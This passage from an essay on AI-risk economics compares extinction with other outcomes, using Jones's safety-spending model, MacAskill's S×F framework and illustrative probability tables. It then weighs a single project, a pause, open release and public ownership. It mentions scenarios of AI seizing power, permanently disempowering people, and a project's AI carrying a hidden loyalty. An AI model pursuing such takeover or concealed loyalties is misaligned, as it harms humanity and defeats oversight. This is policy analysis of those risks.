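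Opinions can also change quickly as AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that experts raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The 2022 estimates of extinction and the 2023 survey of researchers may therefore no longer reflect what the respondents believe.

| Outcome | Closest estimate | Use in a model |
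|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% or 3% by 2100 (2022 tournament) | Usable, but old and disputed |
| Partial catastrophe | 2% or 10% by 2100, including extinction (2026 panel) | Usable with an assumed death toll |
| Concentrated ownership | Richest tenth own 80% of American wealth in 2050 if progress is rapid | Usable for a moderate rise, not for extreme concentration |
| Permanent disempowerment | Part of a combined 5% or 10% (2023 survey) | Usable only with an assumed split |
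| Authoritarian entrenchment | 25% chance of two more large authoritarian countries by 2040 if progress is rapid | Not usable without a forecast of how long they last |
| Value lock-in | None in these surveys | No estimate |
| Fates worse than death | None in these surveys | No estimate |

A modeller cannot add these estimates together because they overlap. A future in which an AI seized power and killed half of humanity could fall under the combined survey question, the catastrophe forecasts and the experts' figure for concentrated power, so the total would count it three times.

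The five-way question that Grace and her colleagues used avoids this problem, because each respondent's answers must add up to 100%. A future survey could keep that format and replace the general labels with specific outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship or a comfortable life without control over AI. If respondents also rated each outcome on a scale from extinction to shared prosperity, modellers would have the probability and the value they need for each one.

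## Which decisions change once all the outcomes are counted?

Until such a survey exists, a calculation that includes every outcome has to use invented figures, so the one below is only an illustration. As in the three-outcome rule, each outcome contributes its probability times 1 − w.

| Outcome if society develops AI | Probability | Relative welfare (w) | Extinction-equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
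| Extinction | 1% | 0 | 1.00% |
| Partial catastrophe | 4% | 0.85 | 0.60% |
| Concentrated gains | 25% | 0.95 | 1.25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 10% | 0.7 | 3.00% |
| Entrenched tyranny | 3% | 0.3 | 2.10% |
| Fate worse than death | 0.1% | −5 | 0.60% |
| Shared prosperity | 56.9% | 1 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.55% |

Jones's extinction cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth is 4.9%. A planner who counts only the 1% risk of extinction would therefore develop AI, while one who counts every outcome would refuse. The second planner would refuse even if extinction were impossible, because the other outcomes alone add up to 7.55%.

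If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff is 29% and both planners would develop it. This assumes that everyone who survives gets the longer life. If disempowered people, the subjects of a tyranny and the poorer 90% under concentrated gains instead live no longer than they do now, their futures are worth less compared with a prosperity that includes longer lives. The total then rises to about 16%, which is still well below the cutoff.

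### Which inputs matter?

The next table changes one input at a time, and some of its ranges come from earlier examples. With γ = 2, w for concentrated gains is about 0.95 if AI makes the economy ten times richer and a 10% tax spreads some of the gain. It is about 0.75 if there is no tax and the poorer 90% lose half of their consumption. The −39 is the lowest answer that the older British health interviews allowed.

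| Input | Illustration | Range | Extinction-equivalent total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 1% | 0.4% to 3% | 7.95% to 10.55% |
| w after a partial catastrophe | 0.85 | 0.9 to 0.5 | 8.35% to 9.95% |
| w with concentrated gains | 0.95 | 0.97 to 0.75 | 8.05% to 13.55% |
| w under disempowerment | 0.7 | 0.9 to 0.4 | 6.55% to 11.55% |
| w under tyranny | 0.3 | 0.5 to −0.5 | 7.95% to 10.95% |
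| w in a fate worse than death | −5 | −1 to −39 | 8.15% to 11.95% |

None of these changes reverses a decision by itself, since every total stays between 4.9% and 29%. With all six inputs at their most favourable values, the total falls to 4.25% and AI becomes worth developing for growth alone. With all six at their worst, the total is 25.75%, which is still acceptable if AI halves everyone's mortality. Whether AI would lengthen lives therefore matters more to the decision than any single line of the table.

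The fate worse than death is the exception. If w is −999, as in the earlier example of suffering digital minds, a 0.1% chance of that fate would add 100 percentage points.

The decision also depends on risk aversion, γ. If growth is the only benefit and the values of w stay fixed, a planner who counts only extinction would develop AI at any γ up to almost 4, while one who counts all the outcomes would do so only if γ is below about 1.6.

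### The same dangers without AI

A future without AI could also go wrong. Suppose it carries a 0.2% chance of extinction, a 3% chance of a partial catastrophe, a 10% chance of concentrated gains, a 2% chance of tyranny and a 0.02% chance of a fate worse than death. With the same values of w, the weighted total is 2.67%, measured against a safe future without AI. These risks raise the cutoff for AI's own total from 4.9% to 7.4%, which is still slightly too low to justify a total of 8.55%.

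If the chance of tyranny without AI were 4% instead of 2%, the cutoff would be about 8.7% and the planner would go ahead. So a small disagreement about that chance can change whether AI is worth developing.

### How much to spend on safety

In his companion paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Money spent on safety reduces consumption now but makes people more likely to live to enjoy the future. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

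s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones calculates the share of GDP that society should spend on safety by multiplying the risk of extinction, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of current consumption. Jones starts with cautious figures, setting the risk at 1% and effectiveness at 0.01. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of American consumption at $56,000 a year. With these figures, society should spend roughly 1.8% of GDP on safety.

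The best policy in his full model is to spend much more, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The model treats extinction as a one-time risk that arrives after those ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Spending is higher than the earlier 1.8% mostly because effectiveness is 0.275 at that level of spending instead of 0.01.

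Nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, so Jones tried 10 million random combinations. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two thirds of cases. It was zero in a third of cases, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation the size of today's raised Jones's 15.8% estimate to 29.5%.

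Jones compares these sums with the roughly 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He called the sums "really shockingly large" in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. Even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

All survivors in this model live good lives. Suppose instead that survivors have a 30% chance of ending up disempowered, with a w of 0.4. Survival is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, or 82% of its original value. The rough estimate falls from 1.8% to 1.5%, and the full model's result falls from 15.8% to about 13.7%.

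*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others assume misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. If it might not, the justified spending would also be lower, because part of the 1% would pose no danger.

Safety spending is worth more if it also prevents bad outcomes besides extinction. In the illustration, extinction, partial catastrophe and disempowerment have a combined extinction-equivalent probability of 4.6%. If safety research reduced all three in the same proportion, that figure would replace the 1% in Jones's rule. The right-hand side of the rule would rise from 1.8% to 8.3%, which implies spending about 7.6% of GDP.

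Spending could also make an entrenched tyranny more likely, because research that makes AI more obedient could help a dictator who controls it. In Jones's baseline, the spending lowers extinction risk by a third of a percentage point. If it also raised the chance of such a tyranny by about half a percentage point, it would do no good overall.

### Survival and the quality of the future

William MacAskill goes further and argues that improving the futures people survive into may matter as much as survival, or more. His essay series *Better Futures* opens with Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.) In a supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2026), he writes the value of the future as approximately

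S × F.

S is the probability that nothing this century makes the future almost worthless. F is the average value of the future in that case, as a share of the value of the best future people could achieve.

MacAskill's example sets S at 80% and F at 10%. Removing every threat to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

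The same reasoning applies to the illustrative calculation, although its maximum is shared prosperity rather than the best possible future. Preventing extinction would add 0.9 percentage points if the survivors faced the same mix of other outcomes. Turning all those other outcomes into shared prosperity would add 7.6 points, about eight times as much.

MacAskill's S covers more than the chance of avoiding extinction. If a misaligned AI kept people comfortable on Earth but wasted the resources of the rest of the galaxy, he might class that future as almost worthless. His two factors therefore also group different outcomes together, and we cannot tell from F alone whether a disappointing future is unequal, unfree or merely unambitious.

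He adds that worlds in need of rescue are probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. Average F is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and expected F is only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what it would be worth if expected F were 10%.

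MacAskill considers tractability, or how much difference extra effort would make, the weakest part of his case. People already want to avoid dying, so they may pay for protection once they recognise a danger, but few demand good rules for using other solar systems. A single company can fund safety research, while rules about space or the rights of digital minds would need many governments to agree. The work might also take too long to produce results if superintelligence arrives soon.

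He replies that AI safety also looked intractable a decade ago and that effort made it tractable. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether that effort has made anyone safer. The research field's growth doesn't prove that it has reduced the risk, so the precedent only weakly supports either side.

The size of the advantage also depends heavily on F, which nobody can measure. If S is 65% and F is 50%, improving the future matters only 1.9 times as much as securing survival. If S is 99% and F is 1%, the ratio is 9,801. MacAskill assumes that F is positive, because otherwise a higher chance of survival would make things worse.

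Economists who discount the future have a more basic reason to disagree with MacAskill, who assumes that nearly all value lies in the distant future. At Jones's combined rate of 2% a year, about 86% of the value of a constant stream of welfare comes in the first century, so most of what MacAskill hopes to gain counts for little.

### Four policies

A policy usually changes the probability of more than one outcome. The next table shows how four policies might change the probabilities of the illustrative outcomes, in percentage points. All the effects are invented.

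| Policy | Extinction | Partial catastrophe | Concentrated gains | Disempowerment | Tyranny | Change in extinction-equivalent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI project | −0.5 | −1 | +5 | −2 | +2 | +0.40 |
| One-year pause | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +0.5 | −0.55 |
| Open release of models | +0.5 | +4 | −5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.20 |
| Wide ownership of AI capital | 0 | 0 | −15 | −1 | +1 | −0.35 |

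With these figures, someone who looked only at extinction would support the single project and oppose open release. Counting the other outcomes reverses both decisions. Different guesses would give different answers, so the choice depends on the arguments for each effect.

### A single AI project

The main argument for merging AI development into one project is that companies would no longer have rivals to race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds this effect less certain than it seems. Governments could slow the race by regulating the companies instead of merging them, and competition can encourage companies to build safer systems and expose one another's failures. China might respond to a merger by speeding up. A single project could spend more on protecting its models from theft, but it would be a more attractive target.

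The argument against merging is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rivals with the expertise to notice a secret loyalty in its AI, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. Legal limits might help, but a project with that much power could ignore them. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging is probably harmful for this reason. The table assumes that the project raises the chance of tyranny by 2 percentage points, but the project would be an improvement if the increase were less than about 1.4 points.

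MacAskill has proposed an international version in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need two thirds of the vote. Each of the nine founding countries could shut down the data centres, and the encrypted model would be divided between them. As a monopoly, the project would have time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, and the partners would make it harder for one country to become a dictatorship.

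These checks protect the members from one another better than they protect everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build human-level AI could become a world government in practice. MacAskill tentatively favours the international project but has become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

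### A pause

A pause gives researchers time to make AI safer but delays its benefits. In Jones's γ = 2 case, delaying 10% growth by a year is about as bad as adding 0.2 percentage points to the extinction-equivalent total. If AI would also halve mortality, the delay is equivalent to adding about 0.6 points, because people go on dying at the old rate for another year.

A planner who counts only extinction would then want the pause to remove more than half of the 1% risk. A planner who counts every outcome would need it to remove only 7% of the 8.55% total. The pause in the table removes 0.55 percentage points, so it is clearly worthwhile if AI brings only growth but falls just short if AI also brings longer lives.

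*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that everyone would be better off if all developers slowed down together, because a company that wins by rushing faces the same catastrophe as the losers. "Everyone" is too strong, since someone who is old or seriously ill might reasonably prefer taking that risk to dying during the slowdown.

Getting all developers to slow down is also difficult. Jones told Gilson that each lab faces a prisoner's dilemma. It expects the others to keep going no matter what it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it stays in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a higher risk of catastrophe may not stop such a race, partly because, as Growiec and Prettner found, people who expect a shorter future become more impatient and invest less in reducing the danger.

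Enforcing a worldwide pause would require authorities to monitor large collections of AI chips, and a government could abuse that power. This is one way a pause could raise the chance of tyranny, as Bostrom fears. If the table's other effects stayed the same, a rise of about 1.3 points in that chance would cancel the whole reduction in danger, even before counting the harm from delay.

### Open release of models

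When a developer releases a model openly, it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run or modify it. This makes it harder for a small group to have sole access to powerful AI. It can also spread the economic gains, because users do not have to pay the developer.

The danger is that the developer cannot take the model back. In slides for his paper on safety spending, Jones notes that nuclear weapons are manageable because so few people have them. He asked Gilson whether anyone could be sure that nobody would press a "red button" if eight billion people had one. If each person had a one-in-a-trillion chance of pressing it in a given year, the chance that somebody would press it would be about 0.8% a year, or 55% over a century.

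Unlike someone with a red button, a person who wanted to use a real model to spread a virus would still need a laboratory and materials, and others could use the same models to build defences. How much misuse matters also depends on how many people it kills. In the illustration, lowering the chance of tyranny by one percentage point offsets a rise of 4.7 points in the chance of a partial catastrophe, but only 0.7 points in the chance of extinction. Open release is therefore much easier to defend if the models could help someone kill many people than if they could help someone kill everyone.

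Competing companies could also sell access to their models without publishing the weights. Forethought argues that competition gives the public much better access than a single project would. The companies could still watch for misuse and cut users off, though they would keep more power than if they released the weights openly.

### Wide ownership of AI capital

Spreading the ownership of AI companies would reduce the danger that most of the gains go to a few people. It would also give people a reason to support AI that enriches the economy, as it does for the household in Chen's model.

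In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to transfer half the stock of the largest American AI companies to a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from his office, estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That is about 2% of average consumption, so it would do little to reduce extreme inequality unless the companies became far more valuable. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that many AI companies are not yet profitable and that the fund could not sell its shares.

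Sanders also wants the public to have power over AI. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, warns that public stakes could become a means of state control. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, objects that the fund would give Donald Trump more power, because the Supreme Court has let the president choose who runs almost every government agency. Sanders's office points out that the president would have to choose from a bipartisan list from Congress.

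*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that a government with a stake in AI profits would have reason to weaken regulation and suppress competition. The fund could therefore make people richer but leave them less protected from the AI companies they partly own.

Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes a passive fund with limited or suspended voting rights, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would share the profits but give up the power to refuse dangerous developments, a power Sanders considers essential. In the table, a passive fund that had no effect on disempowerment or tyranny would lower the total by 0.75 points, while an active fund, which also used its votes, would lower it by 0.35. The active fund would be better only if its votes prevented more disempowerment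 than the table assumes, or if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than about 0.4 points.
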